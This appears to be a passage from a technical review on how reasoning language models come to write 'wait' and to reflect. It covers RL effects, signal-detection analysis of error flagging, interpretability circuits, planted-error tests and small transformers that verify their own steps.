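| Qwen2.5-32B | none | 35.8% | under 0.01 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | zero-RL | 91.4% | under 0.01 |
| DAPO-Qwen-32B | zero-RL | 76.4% | under 0.01 |
| Distilled Qwen-32B | imitation | 89.5% | 3.25 |
| QwQ-32B | imitation, then RL | 89.6% | 4.42 |

Open-Reasoner-Zero wrote "wait" four times in about 2.4 million tokens and scored as well as the two models trained to imitate traces. A model can therefore get most of the accuracy without using the word.

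Models usually pick up the word "wait" from fine-tuning on reasoning traces. Of 14 models trained on such traces from a base model that didn't use the word, 13 wrote it at least 0.5 times per 1,000 tokens. The other, Nvidia's OpenReasoning-Nemotron-7B, also learned from R1's responses, but it mostly uses "but" and "perhaps" to open sentences that other models might open with "wait".

OLMo-3 began writing "wait" before any reinforcement learning. The 7-billion-parameter model wrote it at most 0.04 times per 1,000 tokens throughout ordinary pretraining. After mid-training, a later stage on a more selective mix of data that included thinking traces, the rate was 4.03. Human experts judged 15 of 27 sampled occurrences after mid-training to be genuine reflection, compared with 2 of 27 before it. The timing suggests that the model learned the word from the traces, but the earlier checkpoints solved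 almost none of the problems and so had little reasoning to question, and nobody has repeated the mid-training without the traces. All of the evidence on where released models get the word is observational, since the models differ in data and training recipe as well as in whether they saw traces.

Reinforcement learning would seldom introduce "wait" because it strengthens what already occurs in successful attempts, and the Qwen2.5 base models write the word less than once in 100,000 tokens. If each attempt runs to 600 tokens, 16 attempts at one question contain about 9,600 tokens, so the word appears for fewer than one question in ten, usually in a single attempt that may well fail.

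The exception is Qwen3-4B trained with General-Reasoner, a zero-RL recipe. The base model wrote "wait" once in 434,190 tokens. After training, it wrote the word 0.29 times per 1,000 tokens, mostly to open self-corrections such as "Wait, there's a discrepancy here." That is about a twelfth of the median rate for models that imitated reasoning traces. The same recipe left Qwen3-14B just under the threshold, and in Kou's own run from Qwen3-4B, the rate rose to 0.08 and fell back to 0.03. Kou and colleagues suspect that the word was latent in the base model, because Qwen's developers raised the share of reasoning and synthetic text late in pretraining. Whether that text included reasoning traces is unclear.

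### What reinforcement learning does to an inherited word

Once a model writes "wait", reinforcement learning can multiply the word, leave it alone or remove it.

| Starting model | Further training | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3 7B base | zero-RL (the released RL-Zero run) | 4.9 → 12.4 |
| MiMo-7B base (Xiaomi) | zero-RL | 4.95 → 6.62 |
| OLMo-3 7B Think, after imitation and preference tuning | RL | 3.9 → 4.5 |
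| OLMo-3.1 32B Think, after the same stages | RL | 4.5 → 4.2 |
| MiMo-7B, after imitation | RL | 3.77 → 6.65 |
| Phi-4-reasoning, after imitation | RL | 1.56 → 2.58 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, after imitating 512 seeded traces | RL | 7.52 → 0 |

Kou and colleagues write in their abstract that reinforcement learning after supervised fine-tuning "barely changes" the word "wait". That is true for the two OLMo-3 models, but the MiMo and Phi-4 rows show rises of more than 60%.

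The rise in the RL-Zero run also depends on the sampling temperature. At temperature 1.0, the rate peaked at 17.0 per 1,000 tokens and ended at 12.4. At temperature 0.6, which makes likely words even likelier, the final model wrote "wait" 76.5 times per 1,000 tokens, and 29% of its responses hit the length limit. Looping probably accounts for much of this.

Not every training recipe makes "wait" more frequent. Kou's team trained the same OLMo-3 base for 400 steps with GRPO, the algorithm DeepSeek used for R1-Zero, but left out the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model. The rate of "wait" fell to 0.81 times the base's, while in the released run it had risen to 1.58 times the base's by the same step. With a small penalty, the result was inconclusive. It is not known which part of the released recipe causes the increase.

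In the experiment in the table's last row, the team first taught Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B to use the word by having it imitate 512 correct solutions in which sentences begin with "Wait,". They then applied their own GRPO recipe. Accuracy rose from 41.0% to 77.6%, and the word did not appear once in three million tokens. About half of the fine-tuned model's responses had been hitting the 3,072-token limit and earning no reward, so the training might have favored short responses. To test this, the team raised the limit to 8,192 tokens. The word still disappeared, and they conclude that training penalized the word itself.

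That conclusion goes a little too far. Even with the higher limit, 23% of the fine-tuned model's responses hit it, and training on unrewarded responses full of "wait" would make the word less likely everywhere. The word may also have had no effect in these traces. The team made matching sets by replacing "Wait," with "Next," or deleting it, which is only possible if the sentences make sense without it. Training that removes a "wait" that has no effect may not remove one that leads to useful rechecking.

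### The planted-error test

The count does not show whether "wait" means something is wrong. To find out, Kou's team used the test mentioned earlier, which compares how often the word appears soon after a planted arithmetic error (a hit) with how often it appears after the same steps done correctly (a false alarm).

A model could score many hits just by writing "wait" all the time, so the team used two measures from signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to separate how well people detect a signal from how readily they report one:

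$$d' = z(\text{hits}) - z(\text{false alarms}), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\big[z(\text{hits}) + z(\text{false alarms})\big]$$

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations from the middle, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. A higher d′ means the word separates errors from correct steps better. A lower c means the model is more likely to write the word after both errors and correct steps.

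The base model had a hit rate of 47.1% and a false-alarm rate of 19.9%, which give a sensitivity (d′) of 0.77 and a criterion (c) of 0.46. The final OLMo-3 RL-Zero model had rates of 73.7% and 25.4%, which give a d′ of 1.29 and a c of about 0.01. After reinforcement learning, "wait" was a more sensitive signal, and the model had a lower threshold for producing it.

Suppose that 50 of 1,000 steps in a set of reasoning traces contain an error and that these rates hold for all the steps. The base model writes "wait" after 24 of the 50 errors and 189 of the 950 correct steps, while the trained model writes it after 37 errors and 241 correct steps. The chance that a given "wait" marks an error rises only from 11% to 13%, because most steps are correct and even a modest false-alarm rate produces many more false alarms than correctly flagged errors. The absence of a "wait" is more informative, since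 the chance that a step without one is wrong falls from 3.4% to 1.8%. A reader who checked every "wait" would find 37 errors instead of 24 but would have to check 278 steps instead of 213.

The wording also changed. On one problem, the base model wrote "wait" 10 times and the final model wrote it 36 times, in solutions of similar length. The base model wrote "Wait, is that correct?", while the final model also wrote "Wait, 2 is 2/1.", which only restates a correct value.

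The result was the opposite of what Kou and colleagues had predicted. They expected "wait" to lose its link to errors as it became more common. The idea came from historical linguistics, where a phrase such as "going to" loses its original meaning of movement as it comes to mark the future. Of the six predictions they registered in advance, three failed, one was inconclusive and they did not test the other two.

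The shift also depends on the training recipe. When all revision markers are counted, not just "wait", d′ rose from 0.57 to 1.09 in the RL-Zero run. In the 32-billion-parameter Think model, which was first trained to imitate traces, d′ fell from 0.97 to 0.86, and the model became slightly slower to write a marker. A rule of thumb calibrated on one checkpoint may therefore not hold for the next. The test covers only planted arithmetic errors, which are easier to notice than a wrong approach.

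### Did reflection emerge during training?

Several groups besides DeepSeek have reported that reflection grows during reinforcement learning. Kuaishou's Kwaipilot team, in *SRPO* (2025), trained Qwen2.5-32B by zero-RL on mathematics and then code. They counted the responses that contained at least one listed word, such as "recheck", "wait", "but", "maybe" or "hold on". The counts rose, which the team took as proof that the model develops "self-verification" ability. But longer responses alone would raise this count. If listed words occur on average once per 1,000 tokens, a 500-token response has a 39% chance of containing one, and a 2,000-token response has an 86% chance.

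*DAPO* started from the same base model. It reports virtually no checking early in training and distinct reflection and backtracking later, which it illustrates with an example. The released model hardly ever writes "wait", as the table above shows, so Kou and colleagues regard the example as an isolated case. The model could equally be reconsidering using different words.

*Ring-Zero* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), the largest such study, applied reinforcement learning directly to a base model with a trillion parameters. Between stages, the model also imitated shortened versions of its own traces, but never another model's. It learned to verify its own work without being rewarded for it, whereas the team's 104-billion-parameter model had needed a hand-designed reward to guide it toward checking and structured formatting. This is the best evidence that larger models may come to check their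 work without help, and Kou's zero-RL runs can't rule that out because they stop at 32 billion parameters. But as Kou's team points out, Tang and colleagues don't report how often the base model already wrote markers like "wait".

Some of the trillion-parameter model's phrases clearly came from its pretraining. It wrote "brain fart" when it suspected a mistake, "wing it" before guessing, and "jk". Tang's team traces these to internet forums, and rewarding correct answers would not favor "brain fart" over "mistake". They also found that the chance of solving a problem at least once in 1,024 attempts rose early in training and then leveled off, while the accuracy of single attempts kept climbing. They interpret this to mean that reinforcement learning first unlocks dormant abilities and then makes the model use them reliably, within limits set by pretraining.

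Other researchers reply that base models already reflect. DeepSeek had acknowledged that its base model's pretraining data included reasoning traces. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested for reflection in DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model from which R1-Zero was trained, by giving it 500 MATH questions. Before any reinforcement learning, it wrote "Aha!", "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again." and "We should verify the problem conditions again." R1-Zero reflected more often on the same kind of questions, but its reflective responses were not necessarily more accurate. *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025) finds that reflection appears earlier, during pretraining.

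Liu's team reports reflection in nearly all the base models they tested, including Qwen2.5 models in which Kou's team found almost no "wait". The two results are compatible because Liu's team looked for a range of reflective phrases and had a language model confirm them, while Kou's team mainly counted "wait".

Liu and colleagues also question whether longer responses are a sign of deeper thinking. GRPO divides each attempt's contribution to the update by its length. In the earlier example with 4 correct attempts out of 16, a wrong attempt has an advantage of −0.58, so each token is discouraged by 0.00058 in a 1,000-token attempt but by only 0.000058 in a 10,000-token one. Because the penalty per token is smaller in long wrong answers, wrong answers grow longer. In the 104-billion-parameter model that Tang's team trained, however, response lengths stayed flat when the team divided by length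 and grew when it did not. The two groups disagree about the cause, but both find that responses can lengthen for reasons unrelated to the difficulty of the problem. Tang's team observed this even on easy questions that the model already answered correctly, and longer responses leave more room for unnecessary rechecking.

### Why one small model learned Countdown and another did not

If reinforcement learning mostly amplifies what a base model already does, a base model that never backtracks should learn poorly. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, tested this on Countdown with two base models of similar size, Qwen2.5-3B (the base of the model Lee's team analyzed) and Llama-3.2-3B. Both started with similarly low scores and went through the same 250 steps of zero-RL. Around step 30, Qwen's responses became much longer and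 more accurate, and it finished at about 60%, compared with about 30% for Llama.

The team looked for four habits: verification, backtracking, setting subgoals, and backward chaining, which means working back from the target. Before training, Qwen showed all four more often than Llama-3.2-3B and even the 70-billion-parameter Llama-3.1. Qwen could check its work without writing "wait", as in "8*35 is 280 which is too high". Later in training, it stopped writing such comments and just tried one combination after another.

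To test whether the habits caused the difference, Gandhi and colleagues briefly fine-tuned Llama on Countdown traces that Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote to display chosen habits, then repeated the reinforcement learning. After this priming, Llama matched or exceeded Qwen. Traces with the right habits but wrong solutions worked as well as correct ones. Empty traces, and traces padded to the same length with placeholder tokens, left Llama at 30% to 35%, so extra length alone does not explain the gain. When the priming covered all four habits, reinforcement learning then strengthened verification and backtracking and weakened the other two.

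Priming on Countdown traces also teaches the model how to search in that particular game, which may account for most of the benefit. The team's last experiment tests this possibility using general mathematical web pages. They selected one set of pages rich in the four habits and another with few, had Qwen2.5-32B rewrite both in the same question-thought-answer format, and continued Llama's pretraining on 8.3 million tokens of one or the other. After reinforcement learning, the Llama trained on the habit-rich pages performed about as well as Qwen, while the other improved little. Liu's team had found that additional mathematical pretraining helps Llama-3.2-3B reach higher performance through reinforcement learning, but Gandhi's comparison suggests that the amount of mathematics is not the whole explanation.

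This is good evidence that habits in the starting model matter for learning to search, but it does not show that every kind of improvement needs them. Countdown rewards trying many combinations, whereas a model can get better at ordinary mathematics problems by setting out its steps and calculating more reliably. The main comparison also involves only two models, and GPT-4o-mini labeled the habits.

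### The word and the behavior

A model can reconsider without writing "wait". *Understanding Aha Moments* (2025) cites a replication of R1-style training in which the model corrected itself in complex ways but never adopted the "Wait, wait" tone. In Kou's zero-RL runs on Qwen2.5-Math, nearly every sentence that opened with a revision marker used "however", which can introduce a change of course as easily as "wait". The near absence of "wait" in 17 runs therefore shows that reinforcement learning seldom creates the word, but it is much weaker evidence about whether reinforcement learning creates the behavior.

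A model may also have learned what follows "wait" even if it never writes the word itself. Kou's team inserted either "Wait," or "Next," after correct steps and let the base model Qwen2.5-32B continue. According to their language-model judge, the model revised the step 36 percentage points more often after "Wait," than after "Next,". If so, it had learned to associate "wait" with revision from ordinary text. But the judge's ratings agreed poorly with those of human experts on this test. A second method, which looked for changed numbers, found no effect and then failed its own accuracy check. Kou and colleagues call the test inconclusive.

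Measuring the behavior directly usually means asking a language model to label sentences, as Gandhi's team did. The developers of *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025), a collection of zero-RL models, had GPT-4o label backtracking and verification during training, and the labels did not move in step with their counts of reflective words. Kou's team checked their own judges against ten annotators with doctoral-level training, who agreed on labels for 60 sentences from the OLMo-3 base and a late RL-Zero checkpoint. Adjusted for how the team had chosen the sentences, these are the shares that revise something:

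| Who labeled the sentences | Base | Late in RL-Zero |
|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 1.3% | 15.9% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 1.5% | 12.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 26.0% | 12.9% |

The Qwen judge reversed the trend mostly because it labeled many ordinary sentences from the base model as revisions. Its sentence-level agreement with the experts was moderate, which many researchers would accept.

With so few sentences, the experts' figure for the late checkpoint could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 36%. Even 4% is above the base model's rate, so in this run the behavior probably grew along with the word "wait". But the base model's mid-training had already included thinking traces.

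## Error detection and reflection in small pretrained models

The OLMo-3 base model went through mid-training, so it is weak evidence of what ordinary pretraining produces. Other researchers have looked for error detection and reflection in models not trained to write long reasoning traces. Most of these models have between 1.5 and 32 billion parameters, which is small only compared with models like R1.

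### Heads that compare two mentions of a number

Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *The Validation Gap*, studied how four chat models judge a worked addition. All four were instruction-tuned, but none is a reasoning model. Each prompt contained a short word problem, a solution, and a closing sentence in which the model had to call the solution valid or invalid. A correct solution might state that 5 + 8 = 13 and that Jane therefore has 13 apples. To introduce errors, the researchers changed the sum, the final answer, or both.

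Each faulty solution was paired with a correct one, and the model got credit for a pair only if it judged both correctly, so random guessing would score about 25%.

| Model | Wrong sum, right final answer | Same wrong number in both places |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 60.5% | 12.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 99.0% | 3.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 87.7% | 12.3% |
| Phi-3-Mini (3.8B) | 89.5% | 41.0% |

To learn how the models detect the first kind of error, the team used attribution patching to rank the connections between components. Between 100 and 900 connections, less than 0.1% of the total, were enough to reproduce the models' preference for "valid" or "invalid". Many of these connections ran through attention heads in the middle layers, at the position of the final answer.

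Bertolazzi and colleagues call some of these attention heads "consistency heads." A consistency head attends strongly from a digit of the final answer to the corresponding digit of the sum when the two digits are the same. Qwen2.5 reads numbers one digit at a time, so if the sum is written as 16 and the final answer as 13, head 2 of layer 12 links the two 1s but not the 6 and the 3. If the error is repeated and both are written as 16, the head links both pairs, as it does for a correct solution. The models miss repeated errors because these heads compare the two numbers with each other and not with the true sum.

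The team then ran Qwen2.5-1.5B on solutions with a repeated error and replaced the attention patterns of six consistency heads in layers 12 and 13 with patterns from solutions in which only the sum was wrong. The model then labeled many more of the faulty solutions invalid, which is good evidence that these heads influence the verdict. The replacement does not make the model better at finding errors, because the signal that two numbers disagree came from a different prompt. The researchers also multiplied the patterns by 3.1, making them stronger than any the heads would produce themselves. As a control they patched six random heads, but none were in layers 12 or 13, so the control does not show that the effect is specific to consistency heads within those layers.

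### Why the model does not use its own sum

All four models gave the correct sum every time when asked for it. Probes on Qwen2.5-1.5B could decode the correct sum only from higher layers, after the consistency heads. Processing later tokens doesn't give these heads access to the correct sum, because a head in layer 12 always reads the layer-12 representations of earlier tokens, which the model computed before it finished the sum.

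The researchers tested this by moving the information between tokens. When Qwen2.5-1.5B processes the "1" of 16, its late layers are already computing what the next digit should be. The researchers took the layer 22 state at that token and added it at layer 1 to the next token, the incorrect "6". Accuracy on repeated errors rose by about 81%, presumably in percentage points. The intervention also worked well in Qwen2.5-Math and Phi-3, but less well in Llama. Phi-3 was the only model whose middle layers already held much information about the correct sum, and it was also the best at detecting repeated errors. This fits the explanation, but it is only one model.

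If the explanation is right, written rechecking may help by putting the result of the late layers into the text. Once a model writes "5 + 8 is 13", its early and middle layers can compare the 13 with the 16. The study didn't test this in a reasoning model.

*Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) reports that probes on two small models, Gemma 2 2B and Phi-3, can decode both each model's own answer and the correct one, and can detect errors with over 90% accuracy in the deeper layers.

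The circuit may also be incomplete. Bertolazzi's team identified it using only pairs that the models had judged correctly, and a circuit that explains a model's successes may not explain its mistakes. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) tested circuits for a task in which GPT-2 small (2019) chooses between two names. The circuits agreed with the model on 97% to 99.5% of the prompts it got right, but on only 11% to 42% of those it got wrong. Zhang and Geng's team did not test the arithmetic circuit.

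### Planted errors during pretraining

Reflection involves changing course as well as judging a finished solution. *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training*, by Essential AI, tested 40 checkpoints saved during the pretraining of the open OLMo-2 models with 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters. It distinguishes situational reflection, in which a model reconsiders reasoning from another source, from self-reflection, in which it reconsiders its own.

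For situational reflection, the researchers mostly had GPT-4o or DeepSeek-V3 introduce small errors into correct reasoning so that it led to a wrong answer. For self-reflection, they used the checkpoint's own failed attempts. They added "Wait," to the end of the faulty reasoning and let the checkpoint continue. The six sets of tasks covered mathematics, code, logic and general knowledge.

The models recovered from planted errors at least once in 231 of the 240 combinations of checkpoint and task set. This is a low bar, since the grade-school mathematics set alone has 9,070 examples. More informatively, accuracy rose with pretraining compute, which depends on model size and the amount of training text. The average correlation was 0.76 on a logarithmic scale. Larger models also did better in a separate test of Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters.

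Part of this trend may come from models solving more problems as they are pretrained longer, rather than from reflection. The study counts any right answer after faulty reasoning as reflection, even if the model never mentions the error, so a model that ignores the planted reasoning and solves the problem again would pass. However, responses that DeepSeek-V3 identified as explicitly acknowledging a mistake also became more common with pretraining. One early 7-billion-parameter checkpoint continued from "Wait," by pointing out that 42.6 is not a whole number.

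The researchers supplied the "Wait,", which may itself suggest that something is wrong. To measure its effect, they also tried no prompt at all and a prompt that said "Wait, I made a mistake". Accuracy with "Wait," alone was close to a weighted average of the other two:

$$\text{acc}_{\text{wait}} \approx e\cdot \text{acc}_{\text{told}} + (1-e)\cdot \text{acc}_{\text{none}}$$

Here e is the share of responses that explicitly acknowledge an error. If e is 0.5, and the model is right 70% of the time when told about the mistake and 30% of the time without a prompt, the formula predicts 50% accuracy. A model that responds to "Wait," by acknowledging an error thus does about as well as one told about the error. Accuracy without a prompt also rose with pretraining.

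The models were much worse at correcting their own mistakes. They corrected at least one in 154 of the 240 combinations, and the correlation between accuracy and pretraining averaged only about 0.36. The rate at which they acknowledged errors rose more consistently with pretraining, with an average correlation of about 0.72. More pretraining therefore made the models more likely to acknowledge errors but not much better at fixing them. The test was deliberately hard, using only questions that every checkpoint of the same size had answered incorrectly. Still, the gap resembles the one between planted and natural errors in Phan and colleagues' experiments with distilled models.

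### Raising reflection in a pretrained model

Zhu and colleagues saw the pretrained Qwen2.5-1.5B reflect unprompted in 0.6% of answers. In one of these, the model worked through a problem about a number sequence and then titled a numbered step "Reconsider", without writing "wait".

Zhu's team built their reflection vector by comparing activations at the token just before a "wait" with activations at the same kind of token, usually a period, where no reflection followed within 100 tokens. This controls for punctuation better than Venhoff and colleagues' method of subtracting an average over all text. In both the pretrained and the distilled model, the two groups of activations formed separate clusters. Vectors from mathematics and science questions were similar to each other and unlike the model's encoding of the word "wait". But the pretrained model was given traces from the distilled model,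 so the clusters might reflect differences in the text the distilled model tends to write before reconsidering.

The table shows accuracy before and after the team amplified the vector.

| Model | MATH-500 | 2024 AIME | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 27.5% → 36.9% | 0.2% → 6.1% | 5.7% → 6.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 44.8% → 56.8% | 3.9% → 16.1% | 16.2% → 14.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, chat version | 44.0% → 57.7% | 3.5% → 16.5% | 30.9% → 34.1% |
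| Distilled Qwen-1.5B | 84.1% → 87.4% | 29.2% → 33.5% | 14.0% → 18.9% |
| Distilled Qwen-7B | 92.7% → 93.5% | 55.8% → 58.2% | 27.1% → 34.6% |

On mathematics, the models without reasoning training gained the most from the vector. Appending "wait" to Qwen2.5-7B's answers to make it continue tripled their length on MATH-500 but raised accuracy by only 1.2 points, so longer text alone does not explain the gain. But the vector might only make the model write out its work more carefully. Venhoff and colleagues got a similar general benefit from vectors for the wrong kind of step.

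The team suppressed the vector only in the distilled models, where responses became 11% to 32% shorter and accuracy fell by at most 2.9 points. According to the paper's text, suppression often more than halves the length, but its results table doesn't support that.

### Tiny transformers that check their own steps

Yu and colleagues took another approach and built small models that have to reflect. They trained transformers with 1, 4 and 16 million parameters from scratch on multiplication and Sudoku. The models write steps in symbols and mark each step as right or wrong. A program discards the steps they reject, and the models try again.

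The theorem concerns a simplified problem that takes n steps. Suppose the model proposes a right step with probability μ, the check rejects right steps at rate e₋, and it accepts wrong steps at rate e₊. A wrong step that the check accepts can't be repaired later. Without checking, accuracy is μⁿ. With checking and unlimited attempts, the formula given earlier for a single answer applies to each step, so accuracy is

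$$\left(\frac{\mu(1-e_-)}{\mu(1-e_-)+(1-\mu)\,e_+}\right)^{n}$$

This is higher than μⁿ exactly when e₋ + e₊ is less than 1, that is, when the check accepts right steps more often than wrong ones. With μ = 0.8 and five steps, accuracy without checking is 33%. A check that rejects 10% of right steps and accepts 30% of wrong ones raises accuracy to 67%, with an average of 6.4 attempts. Even a check that rejects 60% of right steps and accepts 30% of wrong ones raises accuracy to 42%, but the model then needs about 13 attempts.

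The experiments show why the assumption of unlimited attempts matters. On multiplications of six to eight digits, the 1-million-parameter model's check rejected 38% of correct steps and accepted 4% of wrong ones. These error rates sum to 0.42, well below 1, yet using the check lowered accuracy from 52.7% to 44.6%. The model has a limited number of attempts, and a model that fails a step once may be likely to fail it again. On the same problems, the check raised the 16-million-parameter model's accuracy from 65.2% to 76.7%.

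Yu's team also tested backtracking, in which the model returns to an earlier step after several rejected attempts. Backtracking did no better than retrying in multiplication but much better in Sudoku. On Sudoku boards with 36 to 53 blanks, the 16-million-parameter model that checked each element of a step scored 46.9% without using its checks, 57.9% with retries and 70.7% with backtracking. The model can recognize a dead end in Sudoku because a mistaken board usually breaks a rule, whereas a mistaken multiplication has no such visible sign.

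### What reinforcement learning added

The models learned to check by imitation, using labels from a rule-based program. Yu's team then trained them with reinforcement learning, rewarding only correct final answers. The table shows the 4-million-parameter model's results on multiplications of six to eight digits.

| | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed steps that are right | 77.6% | 89.9% |
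| Right steps that the check rejects | 23.6% | 1.8% |
| Wrong steps that the check accepts | 2.4% | 55.5% |
| Accuracy without using the check | 56.9% | 73.6% |
| Accuracy with the check and retries | 62.2% | 77.0% |

The model became much better at proposing steps, but its check began accepting most steps, right or wrong. The benefit of the check shrank from 5.3 to 3.4 points. On nine- and ten-digit problems, longer than any in training, accuracy stayed below 3%. Kang and colleagues found something similar in large models, where reinforcement learning improved the first answer far more than the later reflections.

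Reinforcement learning could also make checking more frequent. When the team let the model skip its checks, the checks became more common only if training sampled varied attempts. In another experiment, the team replaced the model's verdicts with ones that had fixed error rates. When these verdicts rejected 10% of correct steps, the model checked 59.8% of steps by the end of training. When they rejected 40%, it stopped checking. This suggests that rewarding correct answers can increase reflection in a model whose check is already useful, and eliminate it in one whose check rejects too many correct steps.

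Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, used reinforcement learning to reward a model only for judging its own answers, not for solving problems. After this training, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct averaged 21.7% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 20.2% for a copy rewarded for solving problems, and its responses were about a quarter shorter. Its accuracy in judging another model's solutions rose from 45.6% to 62.3%, while the copy's rose only to 46.0%.

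Both copies improved only slightly at solving problems. With a majority vote over 32 attempts, the model scored 52.2% on MATH-500 before training, 54.2% after training to solve problems and 55.2% after training to verify. Chen's team concludes that learning to solve problems does not improve a model's judgment of answers, but their 7-billion-parameter model's judgment improved from 64.5% to 68.8% after training to solve problems and to 69.5% after training to verify. The weak check may therefore be a limitation of the smallest models.

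### Changing an answer without words

Some models reason in their hidden states. Huginn-0125, a pretrained model with 3.5 billion parameters, passes its activations through the same four layers repeatedly before it writes a token. In *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models*, Cui and Ye (2026) read out the model's preferred answer after each of 30 passes on 260 multiple-choice questions. In 32% of cases, the model settled on one answer for at least three passes and later switched to another. When asked what starfish are, it first favored "fish" and then "echinoderm".

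Cui and Ye report that accuracy was 34% higher when the model switched answers, and 52% of switches ended on the right answer. In 72% of switches, the abandoned answer was the wrong option closest in meaning to the question, so the model seems to move from a superficial match to a better one. But the study had no comparison model. An ordinary transformer might also favor "fish" in its middle layers and "echinoderm" in its last ones, which few people would call backtracking.

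In *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026) show why comparison with a control model matters. They studied two other kinds of model that reason in hidden states, both built on GPT-2 small. Earlier researchers had found that one of them seemed to search through several paths at once. A control model with the same training schedule, but without the loop that feeds each hidden thought into the next, showed the same pattern. Removing the hidden thoughts from the original model barely changed its accuracy on that task (98.0% and 97.8%). The study did not test Huginn or backtracking, but the same kind of control would show whether Huginn's switches depend on its loop.

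### What kind of counterpart each behavior has

The findings from base models and ordinary chat models can be sorted by how closely they match what happens in reasoning models.

| In a reasoning model | Without reasoning training | Kind of counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Matching a result to the target in Countdown | the same attention heads, in the Qwen2.5-3B base model | same component |
| A direction that triggers backtracking in the distilled Llama-8B | a similar direction in the base model, which doesn't make that model backtrack | same representation, different use |
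| Recovering from a planted error | OLMo-2 checkpoints recover, especially after "Wait," | similar behavior, unknown mechanism |
| Switching from one answer to another | Huginn switches between passes | similar behavior, unknown mechanism |
| Layer-19 features for doubt and reflection in the distilled Llama-8B | none of the 46 in the base model on ordinary text | none found |

The evidence is strongest for the Countdown heads, because switching them off disrupts the check in both models. Consistency heads do a similar job, but nobody has shown that a reasoning model uses them when it rechecks a sum in its trace. This would be fairly easy to test in the distilled Qwen-1.5B and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which are closely related. Zhu's reflection vector probably belongs with the Llama direction, although it is unclear what the vector does in the pretrained model.

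"None found" is the least certain label because the method behind it misses many features. For some signals, such as the confidence and commitment directions that influence whether a model reconsiders its answer, the study that identified them did not look for them in a base model.

None of the counterparts in the table come from a model as small as GPT-2 small, which has about 124 million parameters and is the subject of many of the most detailed circuit studies. Aswal and colleagues found that the original GPT-2 small solved 1.4% of grade-school arithmetic problems, so it would seldom have a right answer to recover. The only evidence of checking at that scale comes from Yu's tiny transformers, which learned to check from labeled examples.
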